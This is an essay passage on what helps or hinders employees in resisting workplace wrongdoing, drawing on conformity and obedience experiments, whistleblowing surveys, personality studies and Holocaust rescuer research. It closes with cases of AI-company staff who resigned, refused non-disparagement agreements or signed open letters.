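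An outside option therefore probably matters most to someone who already wants to object but is held back by what they could lose. Extra income protection could allow a warehouse worker with two weeks' savings to object, but an executive with a paid-off house has little use for it. High earners may also find that no other employer will match their pay, so even a good outside option looks poor next to their current job.

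An employee who can afford to leave can also threaten to resign unless the practice stops, and resigning quietly gives up that chance. But the threat works only if the company needs her or fears what she will say afterwards. Gangakhedkar was experienced, but her resignation didn't stop the Theranos launch.

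## How do colleagues make resistance easier or harder?

An employee deciding whether to object also watches what her colleagues do. At Theranos, Cheung and Shultz discussed their concerns with each other, so each knew that someone else found the test results alarming. An engineer whose colleagues all say nothing has no such reassurance. She may take their silence as a sign that the practice is normal, and they may conclude the same from hers.

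### A single ally

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked groups of students to say which of three lines matched a fourth in length. Each group had only one real participant. The others were working for Asch, and on most rounds they gave the same wrong answer. People rarely made a mistake when they judged the lines alone, but in these groups participants gave the wrong answer about 37% of the time. When Asch added one person who answered correctly, participants went wrong only about a quarter as often.

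An ally helped even when his answer was wrong. In one version it was even further off than the majority's, and participants still erred only about 9% of the time, so much of the majority's power seems to have come from its unanimity. Errors rose sharply if the ally switched to the majority's answers partway through, but less if he left the room with an excuse. At work, a colleague who objects and then gives in may therefore discourage the next objector more than one who objects and resigns, although Asch's students were judging lines on a card and a wrong answer hurt nobody.

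Allies also made a large difference in Milgram's shock experiments, where participants believed they were hurting someone. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo reported 65% obedience in the standard experiment and 10% in a version where the participant saw two others refuse. The two were actors who shared the teacher's work with the participant. One stopped at 150 volts and the other at 210, and the experimenter told the participant to carry on alone.

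In a contrasting version of Milgram's experiment, 92% of participants continued to the end alongside a peer who gave the shocks, up to the maximum. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo take this as evidence that obedience spreads between people just as refusal does. However, by Milgram's account, the participants in that version did only supporting tasks, which could explain much of the 92%. Many employees involved in corporate wrongdoing are in a similar position, because they only prepare a spreadsheet or forward a file.

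### Seeing a refusal and hearing about one

Bocchiaro and Zimbardo's 2017 experiment, in which students who had refused one unethical request were more likely to refuse another, also tested how close an ally has to be. It had six conditions with 100 students each. In five of them, a researcher told the students that his career mattered more to him than a person's safety, then asked them to promote the sensory deprivation study. In the sixth, students only read about the situation and predicted what they would do.

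| What the student experienced | Refused |
|---|---|
| The researcher's request alone | 21% |
| The researcher mentioned that other students had refused | 26% |
| A professor first asked the student to give false testimony | 42% |
| The researcher also wanted the student to attend a series of long meetings | 59% |
| Two other students, both actors, objected and refused | 76% |
| A written description of the request alone (prediction only) | 86% |

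When two actors in the room refused, the share of students who refused rose from 21% to 76%, but hearing about rebels who were absent made no significant difference. The students who heard the news knew that refusing was possible and that the previous student had got away with it, but they had no fellow rebel in the room. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo suggest that the actors' refusal was more vivid, and that a student who wrote the message in front of them would have faced their disapproval. If this carries over to companies, hearing a nearby colleague object will do more to help an uneasy accountant resist than a story about a famous whistleblower.

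Some of the 76% were apparently conforming to a different group. Two students said afterwards that they would have written the message if the two women hadn't objected. One student's refusal looked principled but was self-interested. The student thought the deprivation study was useful and refused only to avoid attending the extra meetings. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo acknowledge that the same people might have done harm if the cues had encouraged it.

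The students in the five live conditions also completed a questionnaire on authoritarianism, which includes deference to authority and attachment to convention. A student who scored 10 points higher, about one standard deviation, had roughly a third lower odds of refusing. Having two rebels in the room multiplied the odds by more than 12. This comparison somewhat favours the rebels' influence over that of personality, because the researchers could control how outspoken the actors were but not the students' personalities. Even so, the model's estimated odds differ only about sevenfold between the lowest and highest scorers.

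### When the wrongdoer is on the same team

A close-knit team can encourage or discourage reporting, depending on who did wrong. In *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation*, Bergemann and Aven (2023) used the 2010 survey of US federal employees to study 2,901 people who knew of wrongdoing by another government employee and had either reported it to someone with authority or told no one at work. Of these, 54% had reported it. Respondents also said how far they agreed that "a spirit of cooperation and teamwork" existed in their work unit.

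Employees in the most cohesive workgroups were less likely than those in the least cohesive to report a wrongdoer from their own group (an estimated 48% versus 61%), but more likely to report one from outside it (59% versus 42%). Bergemann and Aven think members of a cohesive group want to protect each other and the group's reputation, but also trust each other to support them if they report an outsider. Some employees in the least cohesive groups may report a colleague because of a grudge rather than integrity.

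Reporting a teammate could also damage the team's spirit, which would produce part of the same pattern. To check this, Bergemann and Aven excluded employees who had faced a bad reaction or been credited by management, and separately looked only at those who had stayed anonymous. The pattern held in both cases. It also appeared in an experiment in which 294 working adults read about a cohesive or divided team and said whether they would report someone inside or outside it. It was much weaker among 33,755 federal employees asked what they would do about hypothetical wrongdoing. Their relative willingness to report either kind of wrongdoer differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation between the least and most cohesive groups.

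Loyalty to colleagues could help to explain who resisted at WorldCom. Cooper's auditors were investigating another department, so their loyalty to each other didn't conflict with exposing the fraud, but Vinson and Normand would have had to report people they worked with every day. In many corporate frauds, the people who know most are in the same position as Vinson and Normand, because they belong to the team committing the fraud.

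*Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis, 2022) pooled 22 experiments with about 4,300 participants. People were less willing to report someone they felt close to, by nearly half a standard deviation, but more willing to report someone near their own rank, by about a third of a standard deviation. Since people tend to make friends at their own level, friendship often makes them reluctant to report the colleagues they could report most safely. All 22 experiments measured intentions, so the effects on real conduct could be smaller or larger.

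Employees may stay silent out of shared guilt as well as loyalty. *Omertà in intragroup cheating* (2023) argues that people are less likely to report misconduct if they have broken the rules themselves. A team in which everyone has signed a false report could therefore stay silent even if its members don't particularly like each other.

### Managers and co-workers together

A conscientious manager can't easily make up for colleagues who cut corners. In *Encouraging employees to report unethical conduct internally*, Mayer, Nurmohamed and colleagues (2013) first surveyed 197 newly hired food salespeople, most of whom had spent their first weeks riding along with supervisors and co-workers. In their fifth week, the recruits rated how far their supervisor upheld ethical standards, how good an example their co-workers set, and how likely they would be to report a violation. A second study looked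 at actual reports in the field, and a third was a laboratory experiment that varied the behaviour of both supervisors and co-workers.

Ethical supervisors encouraged internal reporting more when co-workers also behaved ethically. Mayer and colleagues had predicted this because they think most employees stay silent by default. Supervisors and co-workers can both retaliate, so a warning sign from either may be enough to keep people quiet even if the other is supportive. The laboratory experiment is important here because a new salesman might rate his boss, his colleagues and himself highly in a survey just because he likes his job.

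In two of the studies, fear of retaliation statistically accounted for the combined effect, but the belief that reporting would be futile did not. Good colleagues may therefore do little for employees who stay silent because they expect no action. In the 1992 federal survey, that reason was more common than fear of retaliation.

### Why colleagues turn on a resister

Someone who refuses to join in can annoy people who privately agree with her. *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008) reports four experiments on this. In the first, some participants gave a speech against their own views and then learned about a person who had refused on principle to do the same. They disliked that person, but observers who hadn't given the speech preferred the same person to someone who had complied.

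The other three experiments used a detective task. Participants read about three burglary suspects and chose the most likely culprit. The researchers had written the descriptions to point to the only Black suspect, who had a criminal record and no alibi. Participants then saw a form supposedly filled in by another participant, who had either accused the same man or refused to choose because it was offensive to make a Black man the obvious suspect. Participants who had already accused him tended to like the person who did the same more than the one who refused. Observers did not share this preference.

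Monin and colleagues explain the dislike as a reaction to implied criticism. The rebel on the form hadn't criticised anyone, but participants who had complied imagined what such a person would think of them. In the third experiment, their expectation that the rebel would reject them statistically accounted for their dislike. A salesman who has misled customers for a year might likewise dislike a colleague who declines to, even if she never mentions his sales.

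In the fourth experiment, Monin and colleagues eliminated the dislike by letting people think well of themselves first. After choosing a suspect but before seeing the rebel's form, some participants wrote about a recent occasion when they had shown a quality they valued, and the others described what they had eaten in the past two days (Reinhart, 2017, *Resenting moral rebels*). Only those who had written about food disliked the rebel. Presumably a reproach hurts less when people have just reminded themselves of something they did well.

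There are reasons to doubt these results. In the second experiment, only 49 participants remained after exclusions, and the dislike among those who had complied could easily have been chance (p = 0.10), according to Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)*. An online replication of the fourth experiment with 75 people, published in 2015, found no significant difference between the groups. Participants again rated the rebel lower than someone who had complied (0.27 against 0.98), but the study was too small to be conclusive. Monin objected that the replication had replaced an eight-minute essay with a short online question. FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a second attempt that also failed. The experiments by Wellman and colleagues give the basic idea some separate support, since people in them saw objectors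 as less warm than those who complied.

If Monin and colleagues are right, an early refusal should meet less resentment than a late one. Monin's (2007) review of moral comparison asks whether people look at others who act morally to learn what is right or to judge their own willpower. In the 2017 experiment, the two actors objected before the students had written anything, so the students could treat the objection as advice. Participants in the detective task had already accused someone, so they could no longer act on such advice.

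Milgram's participants complicate this. They had already helped give shocks when the first actor stopped, and most of them still followed the actors' example. But the actors had taken part too, and there was still time to stop. A colleague who says "I signed these as well, and I'm not signing any more" might therefore find more allies than one who has always refused. This is a guess, because it relies on comparing experiments that differ in many other ways.

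### What retaliation does

Dislike can lead colleagues to punish a whistleblower even when no manager tells them to. *What Happens After Whistleblowing?* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025) reviews 34 studies of the consequences for people who reported wrongdoing. These included dismissal, ostracism and bullying, as well as anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts. Whistleblowers' families suffered too. Many of the studies concern people who had got into serious conflict with their employers, so the review doesn't imply that most people who report wrongdoing go through this.

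Of the 34 studies, 31 took only the whistleblower's perspective, two took the wrongdoer's and one examined other people, such as peers. Researchers therefore know much more about what it is like to be shunned than about why co-workers shun whistleblowers. Some may resent the reproach, as Monin and colleagues propose, but others may sincerely believe that the accusation is false, or may fear for their jobs if the boss sees them with the whistleblower.

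Workplaces also differ in how they treat people who report. Edirisinghe and colleagues cite a Norwegian study in which three out of four municipal workers reported serious misconduct, and describe research linking Norway's relatively small gap between managers and staff to better treatment of employees who report. In the military, by contrast, people may see reporting as a betrayal. But 26 of the 34 studies included participants from the United States, so there is little evidence for comparing countries.

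Colleagues can also protect a whistleblower. Bergemann and Aven cite research in which social support reduced retaliation, particularly informal kinds such as harassment and ostracism. Co-workers can vouch for her, keep inviting her to lunch and object if a manager leaves her out of meetings. Their support doesn't guarantee that she will keep her job, but managers will find it harder to portray her as a lone troublemaker.

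### Being asked to help

Colleagues and outsiders can also ask for help directly. In *The importance of being asked*, Varese and Yaish (2000) reanalysed data on people who did and didn't rescue Jews in Nazi-occupied Europe. They focused on opportunity, whereas other researchers have used rescuers' accounts to look for a distinctive personality. They found that a direct request for help made a rescue substantially more likely, and that few people refused one.

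An earlier version, Varese and Yaish's *Altruism*, explains why a request mattered so much. Someone willing to help might not know how to begin, and a request solved that problem. They might also doubt that a request was genuine, and helping the wrong person could be very dangerous. Rescuers dealt with this danger by helping people they already knew or people sent by someone they trusted.

Many rescuers came to risk everything gradually rather than through a single decision. Yad Vashem's *The Rescuer Self* describes how a friend, or a friend of a friend, asked for help. The rescuer might start by smuggling food or messages into a ghetto, later get someone out, and end up hiding that person for years. Gradual steps can therefore draw people into resistance as well as wrongdoing.

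But people in danger looked for someone likely to agree, so the low number of refusals partly reflects their good judgement. Varese and Yaish infer that rescuers had somehow signalled a readiness to help before anyone approached them. Character may still have mattered, then, but it can be invisible to outsiders. If two neighbours were equally willing to help and a family asked only one, the other would look like a bystander.

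Hiding a family from the Nazis was far more dangerous than reporting an employer, but a request could help an employee in similar ways. It tells her whom to talk to, and being asked personally makes it harder for her to leave the matter to a colleague. Reporters approached both Cheung and Haugen before either woman went public. The reporters too chose people they thought might talk, so their success doesn't show that any employee would have agreed.

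## Is there a type of person who resists?

Psychologists have tried to predict who will report wrongdoing by giving people questionnaires about their values and personality, then comparing those who report it with those who don't. The two groups' answers differ on average, but the differences are mostly too small to identify which employee would resist.

### Fairness and loyalty

Reporting a colleague is usually fair to the people the colleague is harming, but it can be disloyal. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) tested whether people who care more about fairness than loyalty are more willing to report. In the first study, 83 people answered questions about the two values, such as whether they would rather be friends with someone who is fair to everyone or someone loyal to friends and family. They then rated how likely they were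 to report seven offences, ranging from the theft of $1 from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing, if the offender were a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend or a relative. The more they favoured fairness over loyalty, the more likely they said they were to report, with a correlation of 0.28 (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

Next, Waytz and colleagues tried to change people's priorities. They asked some of 142 new participants to write about why it is more important to be just than loyal, and the rest to argue the reverse. On a seven-point scale of readiness to report wrongdoing, those who argued for justice averaged 4.98, against 4.47 for the others. Most of the difference came from offenders the participants were close to. The averages were 4.44 against 3.56 for reporting a relative, but 5.48 against 5.37 for a stranger, a gap that could easily be chance. A repeat with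 151 people gave similar but weaker results. How someone ranks the two values may therefore matter more when the wrongdoer is a teammate than when it is an executive they have never met. The ranking also can't be entirely fixed if a few minutes of writing can change it.

Waytz and colleagues also asked 135 people to recall either reporting someone they knew or deciding not to. Coders judged that fairness had played a part in 44 of 61 decisions to report but only 4 of 74 decisions to stay silent. Loyalty had played a part in about half of the decisions to stay silent. But people explaining an old decision have a reason to name a value that justifies it, so some who stayed silent out of fear may have cited loyalty instead.

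A final experiment came closer to real conduct. Online workers wrote about the importance of either fairness or loyalty among workers like them, then saw a careless piece of work that seemed to be by a fellow worker. Those who had written about fairness were more willing to say that this worker had broken the rules and should be blocked from future studies (4.36 versus 3.72 on a seven-point scale).

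Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025), in *Conflicting Loyalties*, used similar writing tasks in two experiments, with 393 and 192 online workers. Neither found a significant overall effect, although the averages differed in the same direction. They think this is because loyalty can also favour reporting. Sophie Zhang, whose leaked 2020 memo alleged that Facebook had knowingly let politicians misuse its platform, described being torn between loyalty to the company and loyalty to the world. In the second experiment, people who had written about loyalty were more willing to report bad work if they thought it was a year old rather than a day old (5.09 against 4.44). Van Houwelingen and colleagues suggest that distance makes people think more broadly, and so consider the larger group that reporting would protect. This explanation is tentative, because distance had the opposite effect on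 people who had written about fairness, which the researchers had not predicted.

Packer's loyal dissenters object in order to stop their own group from harming itself. Zhang's loyalty was partly to people outside the company, and that kind of loyalty could lead someone to report even a fraud that is making the company rich. So to judge whether a loyal employee would resist, we also need to know whom they are loyal to.

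### Values in the federal survey

In *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019) looked for the same values in the 2010 survey of US federal employees, which 42,020 people answered. They compared 1,764 employees who had seen wrongdoing and reported it to someone able to act with 1,312 who had seen it and told no one. They left out about 600 who had told only friends, relatives, co-workers or someone unspecified. They combined the answers to dozens of questions into 14 scores on matters such as job satisfaction, fear of reprisal and how fair employees thought their agency was.

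Of the 14, concern for others had the strongest link with reporting. Each one-point rise in concern for others raised the odds of having reported by 32%, while each one-point rise in loyalty lowered them by about 12%. In this comparison, 57% of observers had reported. From that baseline, one more point of concern for others would raise the chance of reporting to about 64%, and one more point of loyalty would lower it to about 54%. When Dungan and colleagues accounted for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost, the link with concern for others held, but the link with loyalty became borderline.

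Fear of reprisal predicted whether observers said they would report wrongdoing in imagined cases, but it had no link with whether they had reported it in real ones (an odds ratio of 1.00). That agrees with the 2005 meta-analysis and conflicts with Oelrich, who found that fear mattered more in real cases. Fear may still have mattered to these employees, since those who placed more importance on confidentiality and protection from reprisal were less likely to have reported. The loyalty score may also partly reflect fear of being shunned. It came from questions about worries, such as whether reporting would damage relations with co-workers or make the employee look disloyal, and the answers correlated closely with those about reprisal (a correlation of 0.67).

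The score for concern for others has a similar problem. One question was whether employees would defend other people's rights even if it meant ridicule. Someone who had reported a manager in the past year had good reason to say yes, whatever they would have said before reporting. Dungan and colleagues acknowledge that people may have answered in ways that justified their decisions. They therefore asked 150 American workers similar questions before mentioning whistleblowing, then asked whether they would report wrongdoing at their own workplace. Of the 14 factors, only concern for others and loyalty predicted the answers. This follow-up addresses justification after the fact, but it measures intentions again, and intentions are a poor guide to conduct.

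The 150 workers also rated how much each factor would influence their colleagues. They ranked fear of reprisal and protection from it near the top, concern for others ninth, and loyalty eleventh. If the federal results are right, people underestimate how much values affect whether their colleagues report.

Neither value predicted whether federal employees reported only within their agency or went outside it, for instance to Congress, the police or the press. Their views of the agency did predict this. Those who thought it fair, or who said it had taught them how to report, more often used only internal channels. These results don't support the view that people who go outside are malcontents, or that they are more principled than those who tell a supervisor.

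### Personality traits

Unlike values, which are what people think is important, personality traits are lasting tendencies in how people think, feel and behave. Many recent studies use the HEXACO model, which describes personality with six broad traits: Honesty-Humility, Emotionality, Extraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Openness to Experience. Honesty-Humility, the tendency to be fair and sincere even when one could safely exploit others, is the obvious candidate to explain who resists.

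Bartuli, Djawadi and Fahr (2016), in *Business Ethics in Organizations*, tested this in a game with real money. They put 222 German students in pairs of one manager and one employee, who earned money together by counting digits on a screen. After five rounds, the manager also received money each round for a real charity for children orphaned by HIV. The manager could pass it on or keep it, and if the manager kept it, the employee automatically got 40%. The employee could accept this or report it. Reporting sent the remaining money to the charity, but it also ended the partnership and cut the employee's pay by about 60 euro cents for each later round.

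Of 111 managers, 88 kept the money at least once, and 33 of their employees reported them. Only ten did so at the first opportunity. The other 23 took their share of the stolen money for a while before reporting. The employees who reported averaged 3.38 for Honesty-Humility on a five-point scale, and those who never did averaged 3.00. Fischer and colleagues convert this difference to a correlation of 0.30, the largest in their summary of earlier trait studies.

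In two other studies in that summary, people recalled what they had done at work. In a 2010 study by Bjørkelo and others, whistleblowers were more extraverted (a correlation of 0.26). In a 2012 study by Miceli and others, whistleblowers had more proactive personalities (0.25), meaning they tended to change their surroundings rather than feel constrained by them. Neither trait is especially moral. An extravert may find it easier to start an awkward conversation, and someone who is used to changing things may be more confident that a report will work.

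Fischer and Gollwitzer (2025) found much less in *Personality Effects on Two Types of Whistleblowing Decisions*. They preregistered the study, publishing their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data, so they couldn't choose whichever result looked best. They measured the six HEXACO traits in 724 people. A week later, the participants imagined working as a doctor in an overcrowded hospital that was cutting costs and discharging patients very early, and decided whether to disclose this to someone who could act. Each additional point of Honesty-Humility was associated with 1.30 times the odds of disclosing, but the result was compatible with anything from 0.90 to 1.88 times, a range that includes no effect. All six traits together explained about 3% of the variation in the choice to report.

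People who scored higher on Honesty-Humility judged the hospital's practice slightly more wrong, and people who judged it more wrong were more willing to disclose it. This is some evidence that the trait affects disclosure indirectly. Among those who chose to disclose, people higher in Honesty-Humility were also more likely to do so inside the hospital. Honest employees may therefore tend to take their concerns to management, without the public ever hearing about them.

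*Personality and Whistleblowing*, Fischer's (2023) doctoral dissertation, reports stronger results from a study of real cases. Of 596 people who worked under a supervisor, 199 said they had seen their employer do or tolerate something illegal, immoral or illegitimate. The study has reporting data for 191 of them, of whom 97 had told someone who could act. Each additional point of Honesty-Humility was associated with 1.95 times the odds of reporting, and each additional point of Conscientiousness, the tendency to be disciplined and careful, with 2.64 times the odds. The six traits together explained about 15% of the variation in reporting, five times as much as in the hospital scenario. Part of that 15% is due to chance, because six traits unrelated to reporting would typically appear to explain about 4% in a sample this small.

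Fischer also found that personality was related to whether people reported seeing wrongdoing. Agreeable people were less likely to report it, perhaps because they judge colleagues leniently. People high in Openness were more likely to report seeing it, and Fischer suggests they may be quicker to recognise discrimination. People high in Honesty-Humility reported seeing less, though this link weakened once he accounted for the other traits. They may have chosen more honest employers, or trusted their colleagues too much to look for wrongdoing. A trait could therefore make someone more likely to act on wrongdoing but less likely to notice it.

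### Why the results disagree

The studies asked people to do very different things. In the game, people who reported lost only money, so reporting was easier for those who care less about money. No employee had to face the manager afterwards or look for another job. In the hospital scenario, participants lost nothing by reporting. In Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and van Lange's 2012 experiment, where an experimenter made an unethical request of students, the correlation between Honesty-Humility and reporting was only 0.02. Someone recalling a real case may have had to deal with their boss, their colleagues and the financial consequences for months.

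Results for emotionality, which includes being anxious and sentimental, varied with the task. More emotional people were, if anything, more willing to disclose the hospital's practices, perhaps because the scenario involved a danger to patients. They were, if anything, less likely to report the experimenter in the 2012 experiment, and in Fischer's recalled cases emotionality had no clear link with reporting. Anxiety might make someone worry about patients in one setting and about an angry superior in another.

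Small samples also explain some of the disagreement. Only 88 employees made the decision in the game, so a measured correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true one from about 0.10 to 0.48. The hospital scenario and Fischer's recall study also conflict less than they appear to from their headline results, because a true odds ratio of 1.5 for Honesty-Humility would fall well within the margin of error of both.

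The timing of the questionnaires is a harder problem. Bartuli and colleagues measured personality after the game, when some students had just spent several rounds sharing money meant for orphans. One question was whether they would ever accept a bribe, and students who had been taking the money might have felt less able to claim they wouldn't. People who recall a real case have had even longer to change. Someone who reported a fraud and got it stopped may come to see herself as proactive and outspoken, and someone who kept quiet may have forgotten the incident or decided that it wasn't so bad. Fischer and Gollwitzer avoided this by measuring personality a week before the decision, and they found little. But nothing was at stake in their scenario, so we can't tell whether the timing or the lack of stakes matters more.

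The same uncertainty affects older research on moral reasoning. According to Dungan and colleagues, people who score higher on moral reasoning tests say they are more willing to report wrongdoing, but a 1991 field experiment found that they were less likely to report it.

### What these numbers mean for picking people

Bartuli and colleagues suggest that questionnaires can validly screen for people who tend to report misconduct. To see what that would achieve, suppose that 1,000 employees know of a fraud and 100 of them would report it. Those 100 score about 0.6 of a standard deviation higher on Honesty-Humility, as the reporters did in the game, and scores follow a bell curve. A company that wanted resisters could then pick the 100 highest scorers.

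| | Would report | Would stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 highest scorers | 23 | 77 |
| Other 900 employees | 77 | 823 |

About ten of 100 people chosen at random would report, so choosing by questionnaire more than doubles the number. But most of the people chosen this way would stay silent, and the questionnaire would miss most of those who would report. If we took one reporter and one silent employee at random, the reporter would score higher about two times in three, compared with half the time by chance.

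An odds ratio of 1.3 is weaker still. If 10% of employees with a given Honesty-Humility score would report a fraud, about 13% of those scoring one point higher would. One point is also a large difference, about 1.6 standard deviations in Fischer's sample, so few pairs of colleagues would differ by much more.

Small differences can still matter to a company, because a single report may expose a fraud. If ten employees know about a fraud and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. If the ten came from the highest scorers in the table, it would be about 93%. This assumes that each decides independently, which colleagues rarely do, and that people answer the questionnaire honestly. The game's questionnaire asked whether participants would steal a million dollars if they could never get caught, and job applicants can work out which answer an employer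 wants.

### Rescuers and bystanders

The best evidence that character matters comes from research on people who risked far more than a job. In *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), Samuel and Pearl Oliner compared 406 people who had rescued Jews in Nazi-occupied Europe with 126 who had lived in the same places but hadn't. The rescuers more often described close families and parents who had reasoned with them instead of hitting them. They also felt responsible for people well beyond their own group, which resembles the concern for others in the federal survey.

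Elizabeth Midlarsky, Stephanie Fagin-Jones and Robin Corley found an even clearer difference in *Personality Correlates of Heroic Rescue During the Holocaust* (2005). They gave questionnaires to about 80 rescuers, a similar number of bystanders and a smaller group who had emigrated before the war. Rescuers scored higher on empathy, social responsibility, independence and willingness to take risks, among other traits. By combining the traits, the researchers correctly sorted about 93% of people into their groups, far better than anything in the whistleblowing studies.

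This could mean character matters most when the danger is greatest. Almost anyone might tick a box to report an experimenter, but hiding a family for two years takes unusual empathy and nerve. The rescuer studies also compared people who had actually acted with people who hadn't, which a hospital scenario can't do.

The main weakness is that the Oliners interviewed people about forty years after the war, and Midlarsky and colleagues studied them later still. By then, rescuers had known for decades that they had saved someone, often with public honours and the family's gratitude, while bystanders had known that they hadn't. Either experience could change how people answer questions about empathy and responsibility, or how they remember their parents. Many rescuers had also acted because someone asked them to, and we don't know how many bystanders would have agreed if asked.

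The 93% also overstates how well the rule would find rescuers in a whole population. A rule fitted to a small sample usually does worse on new people. Even if this one stayed as accurate, most of the people it picked out would not be rescuers, because rescuers were very rare in occupied Europe, whereas the study included roughly as many rescuers as bystanders. If one person in 200 would rescue someone, and the rule were right about 93% of rescuers and 93% of non-rescuers, only about one in 16 of the people it picked out would be a rescuer, and the rest would have similar traits but do nothing.

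### Who obeys?

Laurent Bègue and colleagues avoided some of these problems in *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm* (2015). Their participants thought they were in the pilot of a French television game show. The host told them to give another contestant, who was actually an actor, increasingly strong electric shocks. Eight months later, interviewers telephoned 66 of them and measured their personality in what was presented as an unrelated opinion poll. Because the participants saw no connection with the show, they had less reason to give answers that would excuse their behavior on it.

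The people who gave stronger shocks tended to be more agreeable and more conscientious. People on the political left gave weaker ones, as did women who were willing to join protests such as strikes. With only 66 people, these links are uncertain, and eight months is long enough for the experience to have changed how some of them saw themselves. But the personality result makes sense, because agreeable people dislike confrontation, and refusing meant defying the host in front of a studio audience. Conscientious people also like to finish what they have agreed to do.

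Conscientiousness was also the trait most strongly linked to reporting wrongdoing in Fischer's study. Both results may be right, because conscientious people can disagree about what their duty is. On the game show, the host told contestants what they were supposed to do. An employee may also have a safety manual, a professional code or a legal obligation that conflicts with her manager's instructions. A conscientious engineer who thinks her job is to follow the manual may report that test results are missing, while an equally conscientious colleague who thinks the job is to meet the manager's deadline may be the one who deleted them.

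## Who has refused or spoken out at AI companies so far?

Most people who have publicly broken with an AI company accused it of taking reckless risks or serving the wrong customers, not of breaking the law. Juries found that Theranos's leaders had committed fraud, but a dispute about how dangerous an AI model might become rarely ends in a verdict. An engineer may think a model is too dangerous to train, while a colleague who has read the same test results thinks the safeguards are good enough. If the colleague keeps working, he may just disagree with her, and he may be right. He would be a complying peer only if he shared her judgement and carried on anyway, and we can rarely tell whether he did.

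Some disputes concern facts that anyone could check, such as the wording of a contract. Most of the named cases come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, whose DeepMind unit builds the Gemini models; and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

### The letter that nearly everyone at OpenAI signed

On a Friday in November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. OODA Loop reported that by Monday, 505 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought back Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, and Altman returned within days. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, who had been widely blamed for organising the dismissal.

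The signers were backing their chief executive against the board responsible for overseeing him, so signing was not resistance in the usual sense, though many presumably thought the board had acted unfairly. The episode shows that AI employees can threaten to leave together and win. Microsoft had offered to hire them, which made the threat believable, and their OpenAI equity would have lost much of its value if the company had collapsed. Refusing to sign also became more conspicuous as the number of signatures grew, so the later signatures are weaker evidence of what people thought.

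Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, did not sign the letter. By his account, summarised in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he had written a memo criticising OpenAI's cybersecurity, and the company reprimanded him for sharing it with the board after a serious security incident. OpenAI fired him in 2024 for allegedly leaking information that he says was not confidential. The company said the concerns he raised did not lead to his firing. Outsiders can't tell whether it fired him for not signing the letter, for the memo or for the alleged leak.

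### Paying to keep the right to criticise

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI for about two years and resigned in 2024. OpenAI wanted departing staff to sign a promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, which put about $2 million at risk, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI employees who raise concerns.

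After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take vested equity from people who refused to sign. Altman said that the company had never taken any and that he hadn't known about the provision. The dispute was unusually easy to settle because people could read what the agreements required without having to agree about the future of AI.

AIWI cites an estimate that the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, of whom only five had publicly confirmed their release. Most of the 500 may have had nothing critical to say and so gave up little by signing. But their silence is not evidence that they approved of the company, because the agreements tied money to silence even more directly than stock options do.

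Jan Leike, who led research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and said that safety had lost out to new products. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded by publicly reaffirming their commitment to safety and saying that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Sherwood News found that by that autumn, half of the company's safety researchers and most of its cofounders had left, but the vast majority of employees had stayed.

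In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". They said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about risk. Seven of the thirteen gave their names, and all of those except Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had already left their companies. The current OpenAI employees all signed anonymously.

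The signers wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation. According to Computer Weekly, they accepted that once this channel existed, employees should use it before going public. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised them for giving few details of what they thought OpenAI had done wrong. The signers could reply that their confidentiality agreements kept them from saying more. Still, without details, readers couldn't tell whether the company was hiding a danger or its staff just disagreed with it.

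Others raised legal questions. Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the company's use of other people's work to train its models was "not a sustainable model for the internet ecosystem", Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI maintains that such training is lawful. In 2025, a group that included former OpenAI employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the company from removing its nonprofit parent's control, which the group said would breach its duty to the public, according to Fortune. That May, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Others had also pressed for this, so it's unclear how much the former employees contributed.

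### Refusing military work

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the military use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human oversight. Employees of Google and OpenAI then published a joint letter urging their own leaders to refuse too.

The letter had over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, when Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* appeared. About half of the signers withheld their names. The total later approached a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The signers thought the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as Axios' *Google,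 OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports. An open letter can give an uneasy employee something like the ally in Asch's experiments, although a signature is probably less persuasive than a colleague who is physically present.

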